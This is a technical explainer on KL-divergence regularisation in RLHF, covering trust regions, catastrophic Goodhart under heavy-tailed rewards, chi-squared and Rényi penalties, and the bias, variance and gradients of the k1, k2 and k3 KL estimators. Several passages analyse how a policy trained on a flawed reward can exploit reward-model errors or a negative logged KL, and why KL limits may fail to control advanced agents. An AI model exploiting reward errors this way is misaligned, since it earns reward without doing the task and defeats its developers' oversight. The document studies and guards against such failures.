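Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 algorithm from which PPO descends, also uses a KL divergence, but it caps the divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. PPO uses clipping for a similar purpose. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that such limits keep the policy near the one that collected the data, so that the estimated advantage of each action stays reliable. The paper argues that in RLHF the advantages are accurate enough, but the reward is unreliable.

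A step limit controls how fast the policy moves and has little effect on where it ends up. To see this, let each update k maximise the average reward minus β KL(π‖π_k), where π_k is the latest policy. The best next policy is proportional to π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β), and repeating the update gives

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp( k r(y)/β )

If each update is penalized for diverging from the previous policy, k updates with coefficient β produce the same policy as a penalty to the starting policy with coefficient β/k. In the two-response example with β = 10, one update raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.525. A hundred updates raise it to 0.99995, the same as a penalty to the original policy with β = 0.1. The divergences of the hundred updates add up to only about 0.025 nats, but the final policy is 0.693 nats from the original, because the divergence of a small step shrinks with the square of its size.

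PPO's clipping also lets the policy move far from its starting point over many batches. If every batch raises a token's probability by the full factor of 1.2, a token that starts at one in a million becomes nearly certain after 76 batches.

Some algorithms move the anchor on purpose and don't try to keep the policy near its starting point. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) alternates between two policies, using each in turn as the anchor for the other, and proves that the return never gets worse. The anchor also moves in Zhang's method. It is the checkpoint that generated the data, because in asynchronous training the policy must not move away from that checkpoint's distribution too quickly.

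Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the RLHF penalty as acting like a trust region. This is fair as long as the centre of the region is understood to be fixed, but the shared vocabulary blurs the distinction between the penalty and PPO's clipping. A typical PPO run for RLHF uses both, with clipping relative to the last policy and a KL penalty relative to the frozen reference policy.

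### What the reference makes expensive

If a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.69, less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so a policy could in principle come to rely on a solution that its reference produces once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward, so the same solution stays rare.

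The KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response outside the reference's support, the set of responses to which the reference gives nonzero probability. For a neural language model, this is mostly an idealisation. As Zhao notes, the model usually gives every token some probability, but whole sequences can still be astronomically unlikely.

A very narrow reference policy makes training unstable even before its probabilities reach zero. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied control tasks in which the reference policy imitates an expert and outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart is d²/(2σ²). A gap of 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at 0.001. The experiment fixed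 the reference's mean at that of a policy with 60% of the best performance and reduced the variance from 0.01 to 0.001. The KL terms and gradients exploded, training became unstable and returns fell. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

The penalty is much smaller when a policy produces a rare response some of the time than when it produces it every time. Producing the one-in-a-million response half of the time gives a divergence of 6.2 nats. Producing it 1% of the time gives only 0.082 nats, which at β = 0.05 is a penalty of 0.004 units of reward. Such a small penalty is reasonable if the response is merely unusual, but a policy that produces the response once in a hundred attempts still counts as very close to its reference even if the response is harmful or the reward model scores it absurdly high.

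A reference can also be too permissive. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference that is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do, and prove that a KL constraint to it is not reliable for controlling an advanced agent. One reason for concern is that a Bayesian predictor averages over hypotheses. If it gives a weight of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the trusted policy behaves in some strange way, an agent can adopt that entire behaviour, however long it lasts, while keeping the KL divergence to at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues concede that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the theory may be relevant. They propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything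 I mightn't do".

### What a small divergence guarantees

If the true value of a response always lies in a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with divergence D from the reference differs from it in average value by at most R√(D/2). At 0.02 nats this is a tenth of the range, which is a useful guarantee. At 8 nats, the target in one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the bound is twice the range, so it guarantees nothing. A divergence of 8 nats is enough to raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to a frequency of about 63%. At such divergences, RLHF depends on the reward being roughly right for the responses the policy produces.

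When rewards are unbounded, keeping the divergence tiny may not limit the average reward. Kwa and colleagues write the reward used in training as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. In their first theorem, they prove that if rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has average reward above M and divergence from the reference below ε.

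The construction takes the responses with reward above a threshold t and scales up their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Each has reward above t, so together they contribute at least c to the average reward. The divergence is at most about (c/t) times −log P(U > t). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero as t increases. If c also increases, but slowly enough, the average reward grows without limit while the divergence still goes to zero.

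In this example, rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³. The last column of the table gives √(2D), the largest gain that the same divergence D would allow if the rewards were standard normal instead.

| Threshold t | P(U > t) under the reference | P(U > t) under the policy | Gain in average reward | Divergence in nats | Largest gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
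| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 150 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

A further theorem extends this to language models. Reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can make whole responses more likely according to their reward without changing anything else about them. If V has a light tail, its average can't change much when the divergence is nearly zero. Reward then goes to infinity while the true value ends no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. None of this requires X and V to be independent.

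They also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value under the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls to zero. Some weaker conditions that seem adequate cannot replace independence. In one of their examples, V is a standard normal variable, and the error averages zero at every value of V. The error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. Selecting responses with ever higher U then finds almost nothing except large errors, so the average true value never rises much above 1.

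The theorem is about which policies exist and doesn't show that training will find a bad one. With heavy-tailed rewards, the penalised objective has no optimum because the normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence without limit, in which case the true value may rise too.

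A fixed KL penalty and a cap on KL have different effects here. Under a cap, the true value can't rise beyond some finite level, and it is expected to end up near zero. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits yield more reward, but they are rarer under the reference policy and so use up more of the KL that the cap allows. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the policy gains by lowering the quality of its normal answers to free up KL for exploits.

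Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards behave like this, using two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, and so were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings also failed to find one that would raise the average reward much for a small KL divergence. The best string it found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

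The failures seen in RLHF probably have a cause other than heavy tails. Reward models have had light tails wherever they have been measured so far, and optimising against a light-tailed reward model should be safe if its errors are independent of true value. Yet optimising hard against a reward model does reduce true quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that errors and true value are probably dependent, though they allow that a better search might still find heavy tails.

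Bounding the reward of each response prevents a policy from earning unlimited reward, and the pass-or-fail rewards of RLVR are already bounded. But a policy can still earn full reward with worthless answers. Bounding only the average reward would make things worse. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy does best by reducing its divergence from the reference policy, and rare, extreme exploits keep the average high with the least divergence. A bound may also be wrong for the task. Real profits and losses in stock trading are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on clipped profits would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

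### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The divergence averages log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], and the logarithm is what makes extreme ratios cheap. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the average of the ratio itself,

C(π) = E[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

which is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scale. They study offline alignment, where all the preference data come from the reference policy and nobody collects new labels during training.

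The quantity C(π) matters because it limits how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let e(y) be the reward model's error. Rewriting an average over the policy as an average over the reference, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

E[ |e(y)| ] = E_ref[ (π(y)/π_ref(y)) |e(y)| ] ≤ √C(π) · √E_ref[ e(y)² ]

The earlier policy, which writes a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, but its C(π) is about 101. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference's responses, its average error on the policy's responses could be as high as 1. Both figures result if the reward model is off by 100 on that one response and correct on all others. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, C(π) is about 10⁵, 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵, so it grows rapidly even as the KL divergence approaches zero.

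Huang and colleagues use a mixed penalty, β times the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The chi-squared part alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that expresses a reward in terms of its optimal policy. The KL part prevents this. With rewards in a range of width R, the mixed penalty limits the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference to roughly 1 + R/β, while a KL penalty limits it to exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21 with the mixed penalty and 485 million with the KL penalty. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO's code, replacing the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. It also clips the resulting reward differences.

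They illustrate the benefit with four responses. Two of them, a₁ and a₂, are so rare under the reference that a dataset of n comparisons may contain neither. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, and without data the reward model may swap them. With n = 100 there is a 13% chance that both are missing. Solving for the two optimal policies at β = 0.1, with the rewards swapped, gives:

| Response | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | Optimum, KL penalty | Optimum, mixed penalty |
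|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| a₁ | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| a₂ | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| a₃ | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The true average reward is 0.20 with the KL penalty and 0.47 with the mixed penalty. The reference policy gets 0.255, so the KL-penalised policy is worse than the model it started from. Much of the loss comes from a β that is too small for the KL penalty, and raising β to 0.2 brings the true reward up to 0.42. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every value of β.

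Huang and colleagues' general guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy. The shortfall in true reward shrinks like √(C/n), where C depends on that other policy rather than on the worst policy the network can represent. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, that the implied rewards are bounded, and that human choices follow the logistic model behind the usual reward-model loss. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, and the best β depends on quantities unknown in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be arbitrary, for example circular.

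The experiments compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, a common setting for DPO, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. The comparison somewhat favors χPO because its penalty is stronger at the same β, and its policies did stay closer to the reference even when measured by KL. Still, the results show that χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β.

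A later reply to both papers generalises the idea. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cap the Rényi divergence,

D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_ref[ (π(y)/π_ref(y))^α ], with α > 1

which approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and equals log C(π) at α = 2. The policy that writes the one-in-a-million response 1% of the time has a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats at α = 2, against 0.082 for KL. They prove that a cap on D_α keeps the average reward finite when the probability of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. This covers many heavy tails but not the 1/t³ of the earlier example. For that case the Cauchy–Schwarz argument is enough, because at α = 2 it needs only a finite variance.

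At α = 2 with an active cap, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, and drops responses below the threshold. Above the threshold, a response's weight therefore grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues also show that best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under the same tail condition.

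Their bound applies to the learned reward, though, and doesn't establish whether the true value improves. A policy can satisfy it and still use all of its allowed divergence on moderate exploits. In their experiments, Rényi penalties with larger α kept the training reward better aligned with a separate "gold" reward than KL did. They had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for one set of runs, since common open reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. For another set, they attacked the reward model with adversarial tokens.

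Keeping the policy close to the reference may not be the only way to limit the effect of reward errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) removed the KL penalty and discouraged large gradients instead. When the strength of each method was tuned, this did better than a KL penalty in most settings, and its advantage was clearest when the reward model was weak.

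## Estimating the KL divergence from sampled responses

The sum that defines KL(π‖π_ref) has far too many terms to compute, so programs estimate the divergence from sampled responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that efficient exact algorithms exist for a few simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata. There is no reason to expect such an algorithm for neural language models, since the problem is already hard for non-deterministic automata, which are far simpler.

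All the estimates start from responses drawn from the policy. They differ in whether they have the right average and in how noisy they are. (An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient, which is a separate problem.)

### From responses to tokens

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] = Σ_t log[ π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ]

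where y_<t is the text before token t. Now hold that text fixed and average over the next token. The result is an ordinary KL divergence between two next-token distributions,

KL_t = Σ_v π(v | y_<t) log[ π(v | y_<t) / π_ref(v | y_<t) ]

with v running over the vocabulary. Averaging over the preceding text as well gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL_t ]

Suppose the first token is A or B, with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) under the policy and (0.5, 0.5) under the reference. After A, the two models agree on the second token. After B, the policy gives the second token probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the reference gives (0.5, 0.5). The first position contributes 0.193 nats. The second contributes nothing after A and 0.368 nats after B. The policy chooses B with probability 0.2, so the total KL divergence is 0.193 + 0.2 · 0.368 = 0.266 nats.

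Each KL_t is a sum over the vocabulary, so a computer can calculate it exactly. But there are too many possible preceding texts to enumerate, so those have to be sampled.

### k1, k2 and k3

The standard estimates come from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short note by the lead author of the PPO paper. Draw y from the policy and let δ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log δ, k2 = ½(log δ)², k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

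The formulas apply equally to a whole response or to a single token given the text before it.

The expected value of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but individual samples are noisy. In one of Schulman's tests, the two distributions are normal with variance 1 and means 0.1 apart. The true divergence is 0.005 nats, and the standard deviation of k1 is 20 times as large. The average of k1 over 100 samples would be negative about 31% of the time.

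A control variate reduces this kind of noise. It is a quantity whose average is already known and whose fluctuations tend to offset those of the estimate. Here the natural choice is δ − 1, because

E[δ] = Σ_y π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1

so δ − 1 averages zero, and k1 + λ(δ − 1) has the right average for any λ. When the sampled response is more likely under the policy than under the reference, k1 is positive and δ − 1 is negative, so they partly cancel. Setting λ = 1 gives k3. The λ with the least noise depends on both distributions and is hard to compute, but at λ = 1 the estimate can't be negative, since log δ ≤ δ − 1. The proof does assume that the policy can produce everything the reference can. Otherwise the sum misses part of π_ref and E[δ] is below 1.

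The average of k2 is generally not the KL divergence. As *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) works out, it is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the divergence. It is nevertheless a good approximation when the policies are close. Write u = log δ. Since e^u averages 1, expanding the exponential gives E[u] + E[u²]/2 + E[u³]/6 + … = 0, and therefore

KL(π‖π_ref) = −E[u] = E[u²]/2 + E[u³]/6 + …

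The first term on the right is the average of k2, and the remaining terms shrink faster than it does as the policies approach each other.

In the two-response example the estimates are:

| | δ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample is A (probability 0.8) | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Sample is B (probability 0.2) | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average | 1 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
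| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.555 | 0.124 | 0.195 |

Here k2 has the least noise, but as the program draws more samples, it converges to 0.172, about 11% below the true divergence. For normal distributions with equal variance, k2 is instead too high on average, by half the square of the true divergence. This excess is 25% when the true divergence is 0.5 nats, which matches Schulman's measurement. At 8 nats, k2 would average 40.

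k2 is still useful for filtering responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards responses in which the policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. When the full next-token distributions aren't available, it recommends k3 for the average over tokens and k2 for finding the token where the two policies differ most, because k2 is symmetric. If one model makes a token 100 times as likely as the other does, k2 is 10.6 whichever model that is, while k3 is 94 in one direction and only 3.6 in the other.

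### When k3 is noisier than k1

Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, and k3 was also less noisy than k1 in both of the note's tests. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, k3's standard deviation was 1.42 times the true value, compared with 20 times for k1. At 0.5 nats, the ratios were 1.7 and 2. k3's advantage over k1 shrinks as the divergence grows, and eventually disappears.

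Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of k1 and δ − 1 is minus the sum of the two KL divergences. It follows that

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(δ) − 2[ KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π) ]

Var(δ) = Σ_y π_ref(y)²/π(y) − 1

Var(δ) is the chi-squared divergence of π_ref from π, which is large when the policy gives very little probability to something the reference still produces. (Huang and colleagues penalise the divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the policy favours something the reference rarely produces.) k3 has lower variance than k1 only while Var(δ) is less than twice the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the table's example, Var(δ) is 0.56 and twice the sum is 0.83, so k3 has the lower variance. Once the policy's probability of A passes about 0.9, k1 has the lower variance.

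When the policy samples A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, the true divergence is 0.637 nats. k3 is 0.188 for a sample of A and 45.1 for a sample of B, so its single-sample standard deviation is 4.5, compared with 0.46 for k1. The k3 estimate will usually be too low, because ten samples contain no B about 90% of the time. k3 then gives 0.188, less than a third of the true value, and all ten samples give the same value, so their spread doesn't reveal the error. k1 gives 0.683 on the same samples.

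The average of δ is an importance-sampling estimate, which uses samples from one distribution to compute a total under another. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which tests how well samplers match a target distribution, cites a general result that such an estimate needs about as many samples as the exponential of the forward KL, and tends to come out low with fewer. It also notes that the chi-squared divergence can be very large even when both KL divergences are moderate.

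For normal distributions with equal variance, k3 is noisier than k1 once the divergence exceeds about 0.63 nats. At 8 nats, the target in one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, k1 has a standard deviation of 4 and k3 of nearly 3,000. That much noise would make k3 useless for language models if it were applied to whole responses, but GRPO applies it to each token. If 8 nats are spread evenly over a 24-token continuation, each token contributes a third of a nat, and at that size k3's standard deviation is 0.53, against 0.82 for k1. By the chain rule, the sum of the token estimates still has the right average. The assumption of an even spread is optimistic, though, because a single token that the policy has almost stopped using can still produce an enormous δ when it is drawn.

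Amini and colleagues tested the whole-response version. They took a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews, fine-tuned a copy with DPO to write positive ones, and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Replacing λ = 1 with the best λ, estimated from 1,000 samples, reduced the standard deviation to 0.16, the same as k1's. The extreme values came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the tuned one rarely did. k3 is unbiased in theory, so Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability. The average would also be low if the 4,000 draws per prompt missed some very rare reviews, which seems at least as likely.

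### Using the whole next-token distribution

All three estimates use only the probability of the token that was drawn. But a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary before it draws one, so Amini and colleagues calculate each KL_t exactly and add these values up along the sampled response. They call this estimator Rao-Blackwellised, after the theorem that replacing a random quantity with its average given partial information keeps the mean the same and never raises the variance.

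In the one-token example, this estimator always returns 0.193. In the two-token example, the first token is still random, so the estimator returns 0.193 for responses that start with A and 0.561 for those that start with B. Its standard deviation there is 0.147, compared with 0.503 for k1. The estimate is never negative because every KL_t is at least zero.

On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. Doubling the number of samples would reduce it by about as much. The extra arithmetic is small because computing the probabilities already takes more computation.

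Amini and colleagues also claim to prove that the variance is never higher than that of k1. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reproduces their reduction in variance but refutes the general claim with a counterexample. The counterexample uses two-token responses, for which the new estimator returns either ½ log(4/3) or ½ log(4/3) + log 3, with equal probability. These values arise, for example, when the policy chooses A or B with probability 1/2 each and then always writes the same second token, while the reference chooses A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. The reference gives the policy's second token a probability of 1 after A, but only 1/3 after B. Both complete responses then have probability 1/2 under the policy and 1/4 under the reference, so k1 is always log 2 and has zero variance.

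The theorem does hold for each token separately. But in k1 the errors at different tokens can cancel, and averaging each token on its own destroys the cancellation. This looks like a contrived case, and the measured gains on real text are not in doubt. The same paper reduces the noise further by treating the correction as a control variate and fitting its coefficient, which lowered the standard deviation with one sample from 2.05 to 1.90 nats. (These figures are much larger than Amini and colleagues', probably because they describe single prompts and not an average over 512.)

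### Keeping only the top tokens

The main drawback of the exact calculation is its memory use. It requires storing a value for every token in the vocabulary, at every position, for both models. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives typical vocabulary sizes of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. For a response of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the values take up 6 GB per model at four bytes each. The sampled estimates need only one value per position.

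Zhang and Ba's compromise is to handle the k most likely tokens exactly and sample the rest. At each position the program draws one extra token z from outside the top k and computes

Σ_{v in top k} π(v) log[ π(v)/π_ref(v) ] + m · log[ π(z)/π_ref(z) ]

where m is the policy's total probability outside the top k. The average is right for any k. With k = 0 this is k1, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is the exact KL_t. At k = 32, which they recommend, the stored values for the 10,000-token response shrink from 6 GB to about 1.3 MB per model.

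An example with a four-token vocabulary shows how much noise this removes. The policy is (0.7, 0.25, 0.04, 0.01), the reference is (0.5, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05), and k = 2. The true divergence is 0.093 nats. The top two tokens contribute 0.118, so dropping the tail would overstate the divergence by about a quarter. With the extra token, the estimate is 0.107 four times in five and 0.038 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.028, compared with 0.39 for k1.

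The program could instead skip the extra draw and use the response's own token whenever that token falls outside the top k, which would give a standard deviation of 0.165 in this example. Zhang and Ba prove that the separate draw is never noisier than reusing the response's token, and that the whole estimator is never noisier than k1 at a given position. As with the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, the proof does not extend to the sum over a response.

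A cruder method restricts both models to the top k tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) measured the saving outside reinforcement learning, when training small probes to reproduce GPT-2 Small's predictions. Keeping 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 GB to 4.7 GB and raised throughput by 59%, while the probes' final-layer KL rose from 0.043 to 0.054. But the rescaled sum differs from the full KL divergence because it ignores any probability that moves between the top k tokens and the rest.

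### Why the logged KL can be negative

A KL divergence is never negative, but the values in training logs sometimes are. TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, logs the mean divergence from the reference as objective/kl, according to the *TRL documentation*. If the program uses k1, a slightly negative value early in training may be only noise, in which case it should disappear with more samples. A value that stays negative usually means the responses did not come from the distribution whose probabilities the program is using.

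Truncated sampling is a common cause. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the others and rescales. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number. Both are popular for generating text because they avoid unlikely tokens. But if the program then takes log π from the full distribution, k1 no longer averages to the KL divergence. Writing μ for the truncated distribution, its average at one position is

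E_μ[ log(π/π_ref) ] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

which is negative whenever the truncated distribution is closer to the reference than to the policy itself.

For example, suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the policy gives them (0.45, 0.35, 0.2). The true divergence is 0.044 nats. Top-p sampling at 0.8 never selects the third token. The other two are less likely under the policy than under the reference, so k1 is negative for every sample and averages −0.118. Over 500 such tokens it would total −59 nats, which at β = 0.05 turns the penalty into a bonus of 2.9 units of reward. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that this bonus may be easier for a model to exploit than the real reward.

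Switching to k3 hides the problem without fixing it. In the same example, k3 is positive for every sample but averages 0.007, about a sixth of the true value. The documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a PyTorch function that computes k3, warns that if the tokens come from any other source, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

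A minimum response length causes a more extreme version of the same error. The sampler ignores the end-of-text token until the response is long enough, so the policy can put almost all its probability there without being penalized. Suppose the policy gives that token a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other tokens in the same proportions as the reference. The sampled text then has the same distribution as the reference's, but each token adds log 0.01, or −4.6 nats, to the logged KL. Hugging Face's explanation mistakenly describes the reverse, in which the policy gives the end-of-text token a very low probability and the other tokens high ones, which would make the logged KL positive.

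The forum post *Unstable PPO training* reports a logged KL of −5,529.82 and TRL's warning that incorrect generation settings sometimes cause such values. The same log shows an average probability ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁵ within a batch, so something besides truncation had probably gone wrong.

Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution during training, with top-k and top-p switched off and no minimum length. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on asynchronous training, does this too. It also describes a way to keep truncation, by recording which tokens the sampler allowed and applying the same restriction when computing the policy's probabilities. In the three-token example, k1 then averages 0.105 nats, the correct divergence of the truncated policy from the full reference. But k3 averages only 0.005 because the reference still gives a probability of 0.1 to the token that can't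 appear, which makes E[δ] 0.9 instead of 1.

Temperature causes a similar mismatch if the sampler uses it to rescale the model's scores and the trainer does not. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries with disclosed sampling methods, 7 had an uncorrected mismatch during training. Several frameworks added corrections only in 2026.

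## Reward term or loss term: which gradient each estimator gives

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence and uses its value only for logs. The gradient can be wrong on average, zero, or even reversed, depending on the estimator and whether the program puts it in the reward or in the loss.

A simple case is enough to show this. Treat a whole response as a single action, and assume that the current policy has just produced every sample. (Spreading the penalty over tokens and reusing old samples both introduce further errors.)

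### Two places for the same estimate

For one sampled response y with reward r, the two placements look like this:

```
logp = log π(y)          # depends on the weights
k    = k1, k2 or k3      # computed from logp and log π_ref(y)

# KL in reward
loss = -stop_gradient(r - β*k) * logp

# KL in loss
loss = -stop_gradient(r) * logp + β*k
```

The function `stop_gradient` returns its input unchanged, but automatic differentiation, the software that computes derivatives, treats the result as a constant. When the KL is in the reward, k is treated this way, so it only multiplies the score function ∇log π(y), as the reward does. When the KL is in the loss, the software differentiates k itself. PPO usually uses the first form with k1, and GRPO uses the second with k3.

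*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two placements directly by writing the penalty's contribution to the gradient in each as a coefficient times the score function, ∇log π(y). The loss term has this form by the chain rule, because the estimate k depends on the weights only through log π(y). With δ = π_ref(y)/π(y) as before, the coefficients in the loss are 1 for k1, −log δ for k2 and 1 − δ for k3. In the reward, the coefficient is the estimate itself.

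### The missing part of the gradient

The average of k over the policy's samples is Σ_y π(y) k(y), and both factors depend on the weights. The product rule gives

∇ Σ_y π(y) k(y) = Σ_y k(y) ∇π(y) + Σ_y π(y) ∇k(y) = E[ k(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇k(y) ]

The score-function term, E[k ∇log π], describes how the average of k changes because the policy produces different responses. The path-wise derivative, E[∇k], describes how k changes for the responses already drawn. If k averages to the KL divergence, the two terms add up to the KL gradient.

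Automatic differentiation of a sampled KL estimate in the loss gives only the path-wise derivative, because it treats the sampled tokens y as fixed and ignores how sampling them depends on the weights. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out the mistake of taking this derivative for the full KL gradient and list open-source projects and papers it may affect, including TRL and the pseudocode for GRPO. A KL estimate in the reward gives only the score-function term, so in general neither placement gives the full gradient.

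In the two-response example, the policy is (0.8, 0.2), the reference is (0.5, 0.5), and the parameter θ is the logit of A, so the score function is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Suppose the program draws 800 As and 200 Bs and puts k1 in the loss. The gradient of k1 for each sample is the score function, so the sum over the batch is 800 · 0.2 − 200 · 0.8 = 0, even though changing θ does change the divergence.

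But a higher θ also produces more As and fewer Bs. The probability of A rises at a rate of 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, and each response that switches from B to A raises k1 by 1.386, from −0.916 to 0.470. The divergence therefore rises at a rate of 0.16 · 1.386 = 0.222, which is the true gradient. Because it is positive, minimising the divergence lowers θ and moves the policy away from A, back towards the reference.

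The table gives the penalty gradient for each of the five placements, for one sample and on average.

| Placement | Coefficient | Sample is A | Sample is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | −log δ | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | 0.256 |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 | 0.400 |
| k2 in loss | −log δ | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | 0.256 |
| k3 in loss | 1 − δ | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
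| k3 in reward | δ − 1 − log δ | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 | 0.194 |

### k1 works only in the reward

With k1 in the reward, the missing path-wise derivative is E[∇log π(y)], because log π_ref does not depend on the weights. This is the average of the score function, which is zero. The score-function term is therefore the whole gradient:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y) ]

The same fact makes k1 useless in the loss, where its expected gradient is just the average of the score function. This gradient doesn't depend on the reference policy, so the update would be the same whichever model served as the reference.

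Adding βk1 to the loss changes the coefficient of the score function from −r to −(r − β), which is the same as subtracting β from every reward. The intended KL penalty therefore acts as a constant baseline and adds only noise to the gradient.

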